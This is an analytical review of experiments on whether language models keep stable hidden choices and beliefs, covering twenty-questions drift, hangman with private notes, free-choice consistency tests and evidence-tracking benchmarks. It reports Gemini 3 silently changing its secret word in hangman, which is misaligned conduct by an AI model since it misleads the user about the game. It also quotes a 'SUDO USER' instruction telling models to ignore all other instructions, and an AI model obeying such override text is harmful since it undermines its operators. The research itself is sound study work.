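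Models' answers often become more accurate as their chains of thought grow. Zhou and colleagues followed chains of thought on mathematics problems from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Among chains that were still running, forced answers became 8.5 percentage points more accurate for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 20.0 points more accurate for one with 7 billion. These improvements should not count against the models.

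Reasoning can raise the probability of the right answer in every case without violating the martingale condition, because the condition covers only changes the reasoner can predict from its current belief. Someone who knows the answer can predict more. Suppose a model gives each of 100 numbers a probability of 0.7 of being prime and then works out every case correctly. If 70 are prime, its belief that a number is prime rises by 0.3 in 70 cases and falls by 0.7 in the other 30, so the average change is zero. If 90 are prime, the average belief rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The reasoning is still correct, but the initial estimate was too low. The model could have started at 0.9 without factoring any of the numbers if it had learned how such cases usually turn out.

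This reply works for averages over many questions, but not over many continuations of a single question. If nearly every continuation finds the factors of 8,633, the expected later belief that the number is prime is close to 0, while the present belief is 0.7. To meet the condition, the model's present belief would have to reflect the result of a calculation it hasn't done yet. That standard is unreasonable for forced answers during reasoning, so the objection succeeds in that case.

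The drift that Kim and colleagues found is harder to justify. They too looked at one question at a time, but the added text was only a list of letters, with no reasoning that could have led to a better answer. The unseeded lists were in fact less accurate.

He and colleagues averaged over many questions, so the reply supports their use of the condition. But a positive score does not necessarily mean that the reasoning was one-sided. A model whose first estimates are too cautious, such as a 0.7 probability of being prime for numbers that are prime 90 per cent of the time, would get a positive score even if it then reasoned perfectly. We need to know the right answers to distinguish caution from entrenchment.

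For forecasts with known outcomes, setups with scores further from zero tended to be less accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of 0.04 was associated with forecasts that were worse than always answering 50 per cent. This favours entrenchment as the explanation, although it is a correlation across setups, and beliefs across the study still moved slightly towards the truth on average. Contested opinions had the highest average score, but they have no agreed answers to check against, so excessive caution at the start remains a possible explanation for them.

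## Does a model told to choose secretly keep its choice?

When asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, ChatGPT will reply that it has one in mind. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that it may not have chosen anything. On their account, the model makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of remaining possible objects. They describe these objects as being in superposition, meaning that the model maintains a distribution over them instead of picking one.

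They also propose a test that uses the option, found in many chat interfaces, to regenerate the last reply. Suppose the user gives up and asks what the object is, and the model replies "a teapot". The user regenerates the reply and gets "a lantern", which fits the earlier answers equally well. A player who had settled on a teapot at the start would have named it both times.

This result would be strong evidence, because both replies follow exactly the same text. If the model said "a teapot" every time, that would be weaker evidence, because it may have favoured a teapot from the start, or the answers may have excluded everything else. Shanahan and colleagues give no counts, so later experiments had to measure how stable a supposed choice is.

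### Asking for the secret after every question

Luo and colleagues had one model, the proposer, play against another, the guesser. The proposer receives ten random numbers from 0 to 99, or ten entities such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower, indexed from 0 to 9, and must secretly choose one. After each of the guesser's yes/no questions, the software copies the dialogue into a branch and asks the proposer, "What is the specific target's index you selected?" Each index is a single token, so the probabilities the proposer assigns to the ten digits give its latent belief over the ten candidates.

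The drift rate is the number of times the reported index changes, divided by the number of turns. It counts every change, including any that the answers justify, so it is broader than "drift" as used so far.

Luo and colleagues also measure how far the whole distribution moves from one turn to the next, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(P_t ‖ P_{t−1}) = Σ P_t(e) log [P_t(e) / P_{t−1}(e)], with the sum running over the candidates *e*.

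The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change and grows as probability moves to candidates that previously had little. If four candidates have 0.25 each and an answer leaves two of them with 0.50 each, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

The table below gives the main results in per cent. The last two columns come from a judge model that checked the transcripts for contradictions.

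| Proposer | Drift rate, numbers | Drift rate, entities | Contradiction score, numbers | Contradiction score, entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.36 | 22.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.37 | 11.31 | 42.86 | 0.00 |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 28.57 | 11.05 | 0.00 | 4.88 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38.46 | 37.68 | 80.95 | 41.46 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 with reasoning | 54.25 | 27.01 | 28.57 | 7.32 |
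| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100.00 | 12.25 | 0.00 | 2.86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71.15 | 33.42 | 0.00 | 2.44 |

The effect of reasoning varied by model and task. With numbers, it increased drift for Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek but reduced it for Claude. With entities, it reduced drift for DeepSeek, made almost no difference for Seed-1.6 and nearly tripled it for Claude. Luo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overthink simple tasks, and they leave Claude's results for future work.

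The drift rate and the KL divergence don't always rise and fall together. DeepSeek's most probable entity changed on 38 per cent of turns, yet the average divergence was only 0.09. The probabilities changed little, so the leading entities must often have been nearly tied. Seed-1.6 had the lowest drift rate on numbers but the highest divergence, 0.99. We therefore can't tell from the drift rate alone whether a model abandoned a firm choice or never had one.

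The paper's introduction gives a drift rate of 16.77 to over 50 per cent, but its results section and Luo and colleagues' conference poster give 17.37 to 100 per cent. The second range matches only the numbers column of the table, since the lowest rate in the whole table is 11.05 per cent. The 16.77 figure doesn't appear in the table.

The contradiction score is almost certainly the share of games in which the judge found a contradiction, although Luo and colleagues define it as the share with no violation. They mark lower scores as better and describe DeepSeek's fall from 80.95 to 28.57 as a reduction in violations. If so, GPT-4o's favoured number changed on 43 per cent of turns, but the judge detected no contradictions. The judge was told to treat ambiguous answers as potential inconsistencies, so the high scores may be somewhat inflated.

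The samples also appear small. The percentages fit 21 number games and 41 entity games for most models (80.95 per cent is 17 out of 21, for example). Many of these games share their opening questions because the software generated them as branches of a common tree. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

### Training a model to repeat its first answer

Luo and colleagues then tried to remove the drift by fine-tuning a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 1,009 number-game dialogues in which the judge had found no contradictions. The training loss has two parts:

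L = Σ [α D_KL(P_t ‖ P_initial) + β L_CE], with the sum running over the turns *t*.

The KL part penalises the model when its distribution over indices moves away from the one it gave at the first index question. The cross-entropy part, L_CE, trains the model to reproduce the index replies recorded in the dialogues. Setting α or β to zero leaves only one part in the loss.

| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | Drift rate (%) | Games with any drift (%) | KL divergence | Contradiction score (%) |
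|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.83 | 100.00 | 3.30 | 100.00 |
| Cross-entropy only | 31.63 | 76.19 | 0.47 | 14.29 |
| KL only | 13.99 | 95.24 | 1.41 | 100.00 |
| Both | 14.48 | 95.24 | 1.46 | 95.24 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that KL training makes the model's goal more persistent and that cross-entropy training does not. The drift rates support this, but cross-entropy did better in the other columns. It left more games free of drift and produced the smallest changes in the distribution. It also cut the contradiction score from 100 to 14.29. One might expect training on dialogues without contradictions to reduce violations, so this drop is a further reason to read the score as a rate of violations.

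KL training left the contradiction score at 100. A model that had learned to keep one number and answer truthfully about it would rarely contradict itself, so it seems more likely that this model learned to repeat its first reply to the index question while answering the guesser's questions much as before.

The KL loss is also the wrong target for a model that hasn't chosen yet. If such a model starts by giving every number the same probability and then answers that its number is even, the probabilities of the odd numbers should drop to zero. The loss penalises this change and rewards the model for ignoring its own answers.

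### What would a model without a choice score?

The index question assumes that the model has chosen an item. A model that never chose one must still answer with a digit, because the instructions allow no other reply and the software rescales the ten digits' probabilities to sum to 1. If later answers rule out the item it named, it must name another.

A simple calculation shows how much drift this alone would produce. Suppose a model gives ten numbers equal probability and draws each answer from its own beliefs, like the uncommitted player with four numbers. When asked for its index, it always names the first number still possible on its list. Each question splits the remaining numbers at random into two groups as equal in size as possible.

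This model has perfectly coherent beliefs and never contradicts itself, but the number left at the end is the one it named first in only one game out of ten, so its reported index changes at least once in 90 per cent of games. The index changes 1.65 times per game on average, which gives a drift rate of 33 per cent if games last five questions and 16 per cent if they last ten.

Luo and colleagues found that most models drifted in every game, which is therefore close to what we would expect from models that never chose. Drift rates such as Seed-1.6's 17 per cent on numbers need no further explanation. GPT-4o's 43 per cent probably needs one, unless its games were very short, and Claude's 100 per cent certainly does. The calculation assumes that the favourite changes only when an answer excludes it, but a real model's favourite may also change for no reason. The published rates don't separate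 the two kinds of change.

Shkolnikov ran the missing comparison on two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Five yes/no questions followed, with the answers already filled in. Two of the answers together narrowed the ten options to one, and the other three were true of every option. At six points in the conversation, Shkolnikov asked for the number of the chosen option in a separate branch and read the probabilities of all ten digits.

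The script in this condition was identical each time, so no run could have contained a choice of its own. The index the models reported still changed from one point to the next, much as in Luo and colleagues' games. In another condition, the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the context) specified index 8 as the secret choice. The models then assigned that index about 99.9 per cent of the probability, and drift fell to essentially zero. When Shkolnikov asked for the number instead of its index, both models gave the right number in all 160 cases.

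This second condition may only test whether a model can look up a fact in its context. In a variant closer to a real choice, Shkolnikov let the model pick an option by sampling and then placed that pick in the conversation history. The model's later preference matched the pick in about 99 per cent of branches. So these models can keep a choice they have made, as long as it is written down.

The drift rates may also depend partly on how Luo and colleagues asked for the index. They told their proposers to ignore all other instructions when a special "SUDO USER" asked for it, and in the entity version they called this a "critical rule". When Shkolnikov tried these override instructions, they changed the replies mainly where no target existed.

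Hidden reasoning could explain some of Luo and colleagues' mixed results for reasoning models. Such a model might write "I'll pick 35" in its reasoning on the first turn. If the software then discards the reasoning, as standard chat interfaces do, the model has to work out its choice again at every later question and may arrive at a different number. Luo and colleagues don't report whether they kept the reasoning between turns. If they didn't, the extra drift in number games may come more from losing that text than from overthinking.

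### "Is it seven?"

An experimenter can ask about each number separately instead of asking which one the model chose, so that a model without a choice can deny them all. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 models in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told each model to think of an integer from 1 to 10, added a scripted reply in which the model claimed to have done so, and then asked, "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" or the same question about another number. They ran 200 separate trials for each number.

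If the model has exactly one number in mind and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1:

Σ P(yes | "Is it *i*?") = 1, with the sum running over *i* = 1, …, 10.

For eleven of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. These models answered no when asked about almost every number, even though the script had them say they were thinking of one. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models are estimating whether a human guess would be right, which is unlikely for any given number. An index question would have hidden this, because it forces the model to name something.

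A model can have a sum near 1 without having chosen a number. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, but it said yes to 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials, to 6 in 20 per cent and to 8 in 12.5 per cent. The text before the question was the same in every trial, so a model with a fixed number would have said yes to that number every time and never to the others. When the range was 1 to 3, the same model's sum rose to 2.18, so it often accepted more than one number.

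Sampling accounts for some of this spread. With the temperature reduced to 0.1, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5 per cent of trials and to 6 in 8.5 per cent. This is close to a commitment to 7, but it is the same commitment in every run. People asked for a number also tend to say 7, and Huang and colleagues found the same preference in most of the models that ever said yes.

Their second experiment used a longer guessing game, with up to 250 questions comparing the secret object with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5 per cent of games, and GPT-4o mini in none. Huang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object, but their control experiments make this doubtful. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 79 per cent of games when they told it the object at every step, and in 72.5 per cent when they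 also gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on. Most of the contradictions would evidently have occurred even with a fixed object, so they are weak evidence about whether the model had chosen one.

The third experiment adapts a magic trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, then copy the sequence, move some numbers, set one aside and discard others. If it does everything correctly, the last number remaining equals the one it set aside. Among models that didn't write out their reasoning, the best reported matching numbers in 26 per cent of trials, and most did so in less than 6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, succeeded in all 150 trials.

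Even that perfect score doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 kept four numbers in mind. The script supplied the model's acknowledgements along the way, so the model could have picked the numbers after the last instruction and worked through all the steps at once. A model could also pass by luck if it named the same popular number twice. The experiment does show how much writing out the steps helps with the calculation.

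### Hangman and private memory

Baldelli and colleagues tested whether a model can keep a secret it chose itself when it has somewhere private to write. In their version of hangman, the model privately chooses an English word, and a simple program guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers copy the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they ask the model to reveal its word. In the others, they ask it to confirm or deny candidate words, which are the revealed word and four others that fit the visible letters. The model passes if it confirms the revealed word and denies the rest. It also fails if it disclosed the word during the game.

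They ran 50 games for each combination of model and method. The table gives the percentage of hangman games that each model passed.

| What the model could read | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| The conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| The conversation and a private note, updated every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
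| The conversation and a private note, updated when the model decides to | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |

The models are the same in each row, so the lack of a stable word in the first row comes from what they could read. Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested in a footnote that a model could remedy this by recording its object in a hidden monologue or in code within the visible dialogue.

The contents of the memory matter too. Baldelli and colleagues tried four existing memory systems that store and retrieve parts of past conversations, and none passed more than 14 per cent of hangman games. One of them, Mem0, had stored the user's guesses and the rules of the game, but no secret word. A successful private note listed the secret word, "planet", along with the letters guessed and the lives remaining. Keeping all the earlier reasoning also worked, but it took about ten times as much text as the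 notes, which usually stayed below 100 tokens.

Without a stored word, models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS-20B tended to answer no to every candidate, including the word it had just revealed in another branch. GPT-OSS-120B often answered yes to several words. Each question went into its own branch, so the model's context didn't include its answers about other words.

In an ordinary chat recorded in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 switched its secret word without telling the user. The interface displayed summaries of the model's reasoning, which showed that it chose "GALAXY" on the first turn. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the model answered no, because its reasoning now referred to "JUNGLE". Both words have six letters, so the row of blanks didn't reveal the change. This is only one conversation, but it is unusually direct evidence that the model made a choice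 and didn't keep it.

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model restricted to the public conversation can both keep a fixed secret hidden and answer consistently with it. Suppose "planet" and "puzzle" both fit the game so far, and the user asks whether the secret word contains the letter A. The correct reply is yes for "planet" and no for "puzzle", but the model reads the same text in either case, so its replies must have the same probabilities.

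The theorem as stated is too strong because it doesn't exclude a model that picks "planet" as its secret word in every game. Such a model would answer consistently, and a user who hadn't played before couldn't know the word. However, the low scores in the first row suggest that such fixed choices were rare in hangman.

Private memory was less reliable in a second task, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student can practise diagnosis. With only the public conversation, the four models passed between 2 and 26 per cent of these games. With a note updated every turn, GPT-OSS-120B passed 96 per cent and Qwen3-235B 56 per cent, but Qwen3-32B only 18 per cent. Keeping all its reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B either, because in this task it tended to name the illness during the conversation.

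## Does a model keep its answer when every answer is correct?

In a game with a secret target, the model may choose any candidate. Most other consistency tests use questions with one right answer, and a model that knows the subject will give that answer before and after almost any added text. Its consistency may then reflect only how much it knows. For this reason, Tsujimura and colleagues call task-solving ability a confounding factor and propose using questions on which every option is correct.

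### How much agreement does skill produce?

Suppose a model answers a question with four options, reads some more text and answers again. It works out each answer from scratch, so the second doesn't depend on the first. Each answer is right with probability *p*, and the three wrong options are equally likely.

The model is right both times with probability p². It picks the same wrong option both times with probability 3 × ((1 − p)/3)², which simplifies to (1 − p)²/3. The total is

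P(same answer) = p² + (1 − p)²/3.

The probability that the two answers agree is about 0.81 at p = 0.9 and about 0.33 at p = 0.5. A model whose accuracy rises from 50 to 90 per cent would therefore seem more than twice as consistent. Its answers agree because both depend on the truth, although the model carries nothing over from one answer to the next.

Calculating this figure from a model's accuracy and subtracting it would rely on assumptions that are too simple. If all the errors fell on one tempting wrong option, agreement at p = 0.5 would be 0.50 instead of 0.33. Questions also differ in difficulty. A model that always knows the answer to half the questions and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of 62.5 per cent. The formula gives an agreement of 44 per cent for that accuracy, but the true agreement is 62.5 per cent.

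Li and colleagues start only from correct answers, but this doesn't separate firmness from skill. A model that solved each question afresh would repeat a correct answer with probability *p*, its chance of getting the question right, so a more skilful model would still look firmer.

### Questions with no wrong option

The question "Which of these numbers is even?" with the options 12, 30, 48 and 66 has four correct answers, so knowing about even numbers gives a model no reason to prefer 48. If the model favours 48 both before and after an irrelevant sentence is added to its context, that knowledge can't explain the agreement.

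A habit of choosing a particular position can make a model repeat its answer. A model that always picks option A is perfectly consistent without holding any belief about the numbers. The simplest control is to list the options in a different order the second time. The table shows the percentage of trials in which three imaginary models would pick the same number twice.

| What the model does | Same order | Random new order | New order in which every option moves |
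|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks option A | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Always picks 48 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Picks at random | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The first two models look the same in the original order but differ in a new one. Reordering can't show whether the second model settled on 48 during this conversation or would tend to pick it in any conversation. Many models, for example, tend to pick 7 when asked to think of a number.

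The third model looks very inconsistent, although it may assign each number 0.25 throughout. In general, if a model draws both answers independently from the same probabilities q_i, they agree with probability

Σ q_i², with the sum running over the options.

The chance that two independently sampled answers match is 0.30 for a model with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and 0.52 for one with 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Neither model's beliefs have changed, so the two are equally consistent, and the second scores higher only because it prefers one answer more strongly. Comparing each model's probabilities before and after the context grows avoids mistaking that preference for consistency.

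Removing the wrong answers also means that no answer the model prefers can be false, so "belief" is a rather strong word for its preference. A free-choice test can show whether the preference persists, but a model might treat an arbitrary preference for 48 differently from a conclusion it has reasons for.

### Size, code and mathematics

Tsujimura and colleagues use this idea in a multiple-choice test that compares a model's belief before and after its context grows. An apparent inconsistency can have several causes at once, so the test also lets them isolate reasoning failures and biases.

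Suppose a model is choosing among the even numbers 12, 30 and 48 (this example is not from the paper). It favours 48, then reads "The number is less than 40." It should now switch to 12 or 30, and staying with 48 would be a reasoning failure. Anyone who counted only changes would mark the switch as an error and staying with 48 as a success.

Tsujimura and colleagues first find that belief consistency does not improve with model size alone. It does improve with continual pre-training on code and mathematics, which means taking a model already trained on general text and training it further to predict code and mathematical writing. But models trained this way also show more logical failures. They conclude that belief consistency and superficial consistency are not necessarily directly linked, which fits the earlier distinction between latent and explicit consistency.

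The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so they are better treated as a reason to distinguish the two properties than as advice on how to train a model. The finding about model size also doesn't rule out that larger models are more consistent when something else, such as their training data, changes too.

### Two ways to continue 7, 11, 15

An earlier experiment seemed to show that more capable models are more consistent when several answers are correct. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models short integer sequences with more than one valid continuation.

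For example, the sequence 7, 11, 15 fits more than one rule. The rule 4x + 3 produces it for x = 1, 2, 3 and continues with 19. Another rule multiplies x by 3 and combines the result with 3 using "bitwise or", an operation that writes both numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever either has a 1. This rule gives 7, 11, 15 for x = 2, 3, 4, but the next number is 15 again. The prompt listed the permitted types of rule, so the model had enough information to notice the ambiguity.

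Bartsch and colleagues asked models for the next number in a sequence and, in a separate context, for the rule as a short Python function. They counted the answers as consistent if the rule generated the whole sequence, including the model's own continuation. The models always chose the most likely token. The table gives percentages. The two accuracy columns come from sequences with only one valid continuation, and the last column is the consistency they would expect if a model with that accuracy chose among valid answers at random.

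| Model | Correct next number | Correct rule | Consistency | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 65.95 | 31.18 | 66.86 | 8.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.56 | 50.25 | 74.68 | 10.02 |
| GPT-4 | 78.64 | 59.05 | 82.22 | 15.22 |

All three models were far more consistent than if they had chosen at random, and the more capable models were more consistent. Changing the instructions made little difference. Even when the prompt told the models to choose randomly among the possible rules, their answers matched about as often.

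Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, however. Suppose every sequence had exactly two valid continuations, and a model chose the simpler one 90 per cent of the time in each context, independently. Its answers would match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of cases, the same as GPT-4's. A preference for simple rules concerns content, unlike a habit of picking option A, and it would explain why telling the models to choose randomly had so little effect. But the model would apply the same preference to every sequence.

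The consistency score also depends on skill, because finding a rule is hard and a model that writes a faulty one counts as inconsistent however firmly it favours one continuation. When Bartsch and colleagues repeated the test with binary numbers, they found a very strong correlation between giving correct rules and being consistent. Some of the rise from 67 to 82 per cent may therefore reflect better arithmetic. A multiple-choice test that supplies all the correct options avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to find a rule.

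The experiment also uses two separate context windows instead of extending one. Each window contains the sequence but not the model's answer from the other, so the experiment tests whether the same preference appears in two different tasks, not whether it persists as a conversation grows.

### Are the other answers still there?

Always taking the most likely token hides how much probability the remaining answers have. Bartsch and colleagues examined this in text-davinci-003, the only one of their models whose token probabilities they could obtain. They counted a valid alternative *c*′ as one the model had worked out if it was more probable than every incorrect continuation *z*:

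P(c′ | S) > P(z | S) for every incorrect *z*,

where *S* is the sequence. Valid continuations almost always passed this test. Valid rules, which the researchers presented as multiple-choice options, passed at most 30 per cent of the time.

Bartsch and colleagues conclude from the result for continuations that even a highly consistent model computes several possible answers and usually gives the alternatives significant weight. The first claim is plausible, since the model ranked valid numbers above wrong ones, but the second is doubtful. The median log probability was about −13.8 for valid continuations that the model didn't choose and about −20.7 for invalid ones. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities are roughly one in a million and one in a billion. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce an answer with a one-in-a-million chance. Half of the unchosen valid continuations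 had a higher probability than that, so some may have had significant weight, but the ranking test doesn't identify them.

The probabilities may also misrepresent how undecided the model was. Bartsch and colleagues note that training on human ratings can make a model concentrate its probability on a few tokens, so their test uses only the order of the probabilities.

The models rarely gave wrong answers when asked for every valid one, but they found at most 41 per cent of the valid continuations and 49 per cent of the valid rules. When asked about their own consistency, the two weaker models tended to call their answers consistent when they weren't, while GPT-4 underestimated how consistent it was.

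### Do larger models do better on related tests?

The three OpenAI models differed in training data and methods as well as in capability, so comparing them gives little evidence about the effect of size alone. The comparison therefore doesn't conflict with what Tsujimura and colleagues found.

Other evidence on size is mixed. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* tested whether models that accept a statement A, and accept that A implies B, also accept B. Larger models in the Claude and Mistral families tended to be somewhat more coherent, but Claude 1.2 was an exception to this trend and the most accurate and coherent model of all. These questions have right answers, so the skill confound applies to them too.

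Choices between values usually have no agreed right answer. *Incoherent Values?*, a preprint, responds to an influential experiment in which surprisingly coherent values seemed to emerge as models got larger. The preprint varies the options to look for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B and B to A+, although A+ is better than A. It concludes that models are still some way from being fully coherent. A model could avoid such circles at every point in a conversation and still change its preferences from one point to the next.

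Measuring calibration can't replace testing consistency directly either. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) found that models' calibration was not strongly correlated with how often they showed the inconsistent behaviour the paper studied.

### Why might steadier beliefs come with more logical failures?

Tsujimura and colleagues describe this combination as seemingly contradictory. The explanations below are conjectures, and several could be true at once.

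Training on code and mathematics may teach a model to keep things fixed. A program sets a variable and uses it forty lines later, and a proof that begins "let *n* be even" relies on that assumption for the next page. To predict such text well, a model must treat what was set at the start as unchanged throughout, and it might then treat its own preferences the same way. However, the program and the proof state these things in writing, while a latent belief is not written down. The idea also doesn't explain the logical failures. They might have a separate cause, since further training on one kind of text can weaken a model's other abilities, perhaps including its ability to follow an argument in ordinary conversation.

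Stubbornness would explain both effects, because a model that keeps favouring 48 after reading that the number is less than 40 changes its answer less often and makes more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues designed their test to isolate reasoning failures, so this explanation would apply only if some stubborn answers still counted as consistent.

The extra failures might also come from how failures are counted. Suppose researchers can recognise a logical failure only in trials where the model doesn't drift. If the model drifts in 40 of 100 trials, and 10 per cent of the other 60 contain a logical failure, they find 6. If further training reduces drift to 10 trials, the same 10 per cent rate produces 9 failures in the remaining 90. The number of failures found rises by half, although the model reasons no worse than before.

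None of this implies that training aimed at reasoning makes models less logical. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* tests models on Japanese syllogisms in which logic conflicts with common beliefs. Among models built for reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored about 99 per cent and GPT-5 mini up to 99.7 per cent, compared with around 80 per cent for GPT-4o. The paper attributes such results more to explicit optimisation for reasoning than to size or specialisation in Japanese. Continual pre-training on code and mathematics differs because it teaches a model to predict text that contains reasoning, without necessarily rewarding it for reaching correct conclusions itself.

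Stubbornness would be the easiest of these explanations to test. In half of the trials, researchers could add a sentence that rules out the model's favoured answer, and in the other half they could add an irrelevant sentence. A stubborn model would tend to keep its answer in both halves, while a consistent one would keep it only after the irrelevant sentence.

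## Do beliefs change only when the added text gives a reason?

A test for stubbornness should include relevant evidence, irrelevant sentences, and text that contains no evidence but still pushes the model towards an answer, such as flattery or a confident assertion. A consistent belief should therefore update on relevant evidence, stay the same when new evidence doesn't bear on the answer, and ignore noise.

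Suppose a model has to find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, and only three rules are possible: the numbers ascend, they are all even, or they add up to more than 10. The user says which sets fit the rule.

| Added text | Rules still possible | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| "2, 4, 6 fits." | Ascending, even, sum above 10 | Keep all three |
| "8, 6, 4 fits." | Even, sum above 10 | Update |
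| "2, 6, 10 fits." | Even, sum above 10 | Stay put |
| "Great work! It must be the ascending rule." | Even, sum above 10 | Ignore the noise |
| "Correction: 8, 6, 4 doesn't fit." | Ascending | Update |

The correction is probably the hardest step, because the model has to restore a rule it had excluded and drop the two it had kept. The praise counts as noise only because the labelled sets are the only evidence in this game. In ordinary conversation, an expert's opinion is often evidence, and a model would be wrong to ignore it completely.

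### Tracking evidence in a closed world

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests the three demands with a benchmark called BeliefTrack, which has two tasks. Rule Discovery works like the example above. In Circuit Diagnosis, the model uses a series of instrument readings to look for the fault in an electrical circuit, such as a battery with no output. After each turn, the model lists every candidate rule or fault that the evidence still allows. Both tasks have a fixed set of candidates and need no outside knowledge, so a program can work out the correct list exactly and compare it with the model's.

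Xu and colleagues count three kinds of failure:

- Failed Stay: the model gives a wrong list when the new evidence only confirms what earlier evidence had established.
- Failed Update: the model gives a wrong list just after the user corrects an earlier piece of evidence.
- Failed Isolation: the model gives the right list in a clean conversation, but a wrong one when the researchers add noise to the same conversation.

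They tested two small open models and two remedies. One remedy is a prompt that explains how to track the evidence. The other trains the model on one of the two tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

| Model and remedy | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
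| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| with the prompt | 79.0 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 48.0 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| trained on rules | 0.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 28.3 | 35.0 |
| trained on circuits | 42.0 | 74.0 | 57.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| with the prompt | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| trained on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
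| trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

The scoring is strict because an example fails if any of its repeated runs fails. With three runs per example, a model that fails 20 per cent of runs would fail 49 per cent of examples.

Failed Stay also doesn't require the model to have changed its answer. It covers any wrong list given after the correct list has stopped changing, even one the model gave throughout. Failed Isolation is better evidence of an unjustified change, since the model must first get the clean conversation right, but chance contributes here too. A model that is right half the time, with or without noise, would get the clean run right and the noisy run wrong in a quarter of pairs, and at least once in 58 per cent of examples with three pairs each. The two isolation figures for Qwen3.5-9B also come from only 43 examples per task.

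The noise does seem to matter, because failures increased most when a false hint came from a supposed authority. Flattery usually had the next largest effect, followed by time pressure and emotional appeals. The original models also failed more often as redundant evidence accumulated and as the gap between a mistake and its correction grew. In a pilot with 135 noisy rule examples, the larger models GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus also made substantial errors.

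The training gives credit for partly correct lists:

reward = (candidates in both lists) / (candidates in either list).

If the correct list has two rules and the model names only one of them, it scores 0.5. Training reduced the failure rates by 70.9 per cent on average across both models, both tasks and all three kinds of failure. The gains carried over from one task to the other, and Failed Isolation fell even though the training examples contained no noise. The reason may simply be that the models got better at eliminating candidates, since a model that can work out the right list has less need for a hint.

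The lists are written answers, which may differ from the model's latent belief, so Xu and colleagues also cut conversations short and asked the model to rank all the candidates. In the failed cases, candidates that the evidence still supported fell in the ranking, and they often stayed low after a correction should have restored them. Sometimes the original model ranked a supported candidate first but still left it off its list. So part of the problem seems to be in how the model turns a preference into a written answer.

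Finally, the researchers tried steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. They took examples that the original model got wrong and the trained model got right, averaged the difference between the two models' activations, and added it to the original model's activations. Failures fell by 46.1 per cent on average. For Rule Discovery, however, they chose the steering layer and strength using the same examples they scored it on. The original model had failed all of those examples, so the test couldn't show whether steering also makes correct answers wrong. Circuit Diagnosis is a fairer test because they kept the settings from Rule Discovery, and failures fell there too, though by less.

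### Perfect agreement and a wrong majority

A model can give the same correct answer every time it is asked and still abandon it when other agents disagree. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 samples. (A figure in the paper gives the number as 955.) They then showed the model a conversation in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, and its accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent. In one case, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer after six agents named Jacob Palis.

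A unanimous majority is about the strongest form of peer pressure, although the researchers describe the interference as mild. The agreement is also arguably evidence for the majority's answer, since several independent sources rarely make the same mistake, and the model had no way to know that the researchers had invented these sources. The experiment still shows that 30 matching samples from one context are weak evidence that a model will keep its answer when new text is added.

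The figure of 33.8 per cent may also be unusually low. In a later experiment, the same model again faced unanimously wrong peers, and its accuracy was 62 per cent on one group of questions and 81 per cent on another. The groups differ in their neighbour-consistency score, which measures how well the model knows related facts:

S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m).

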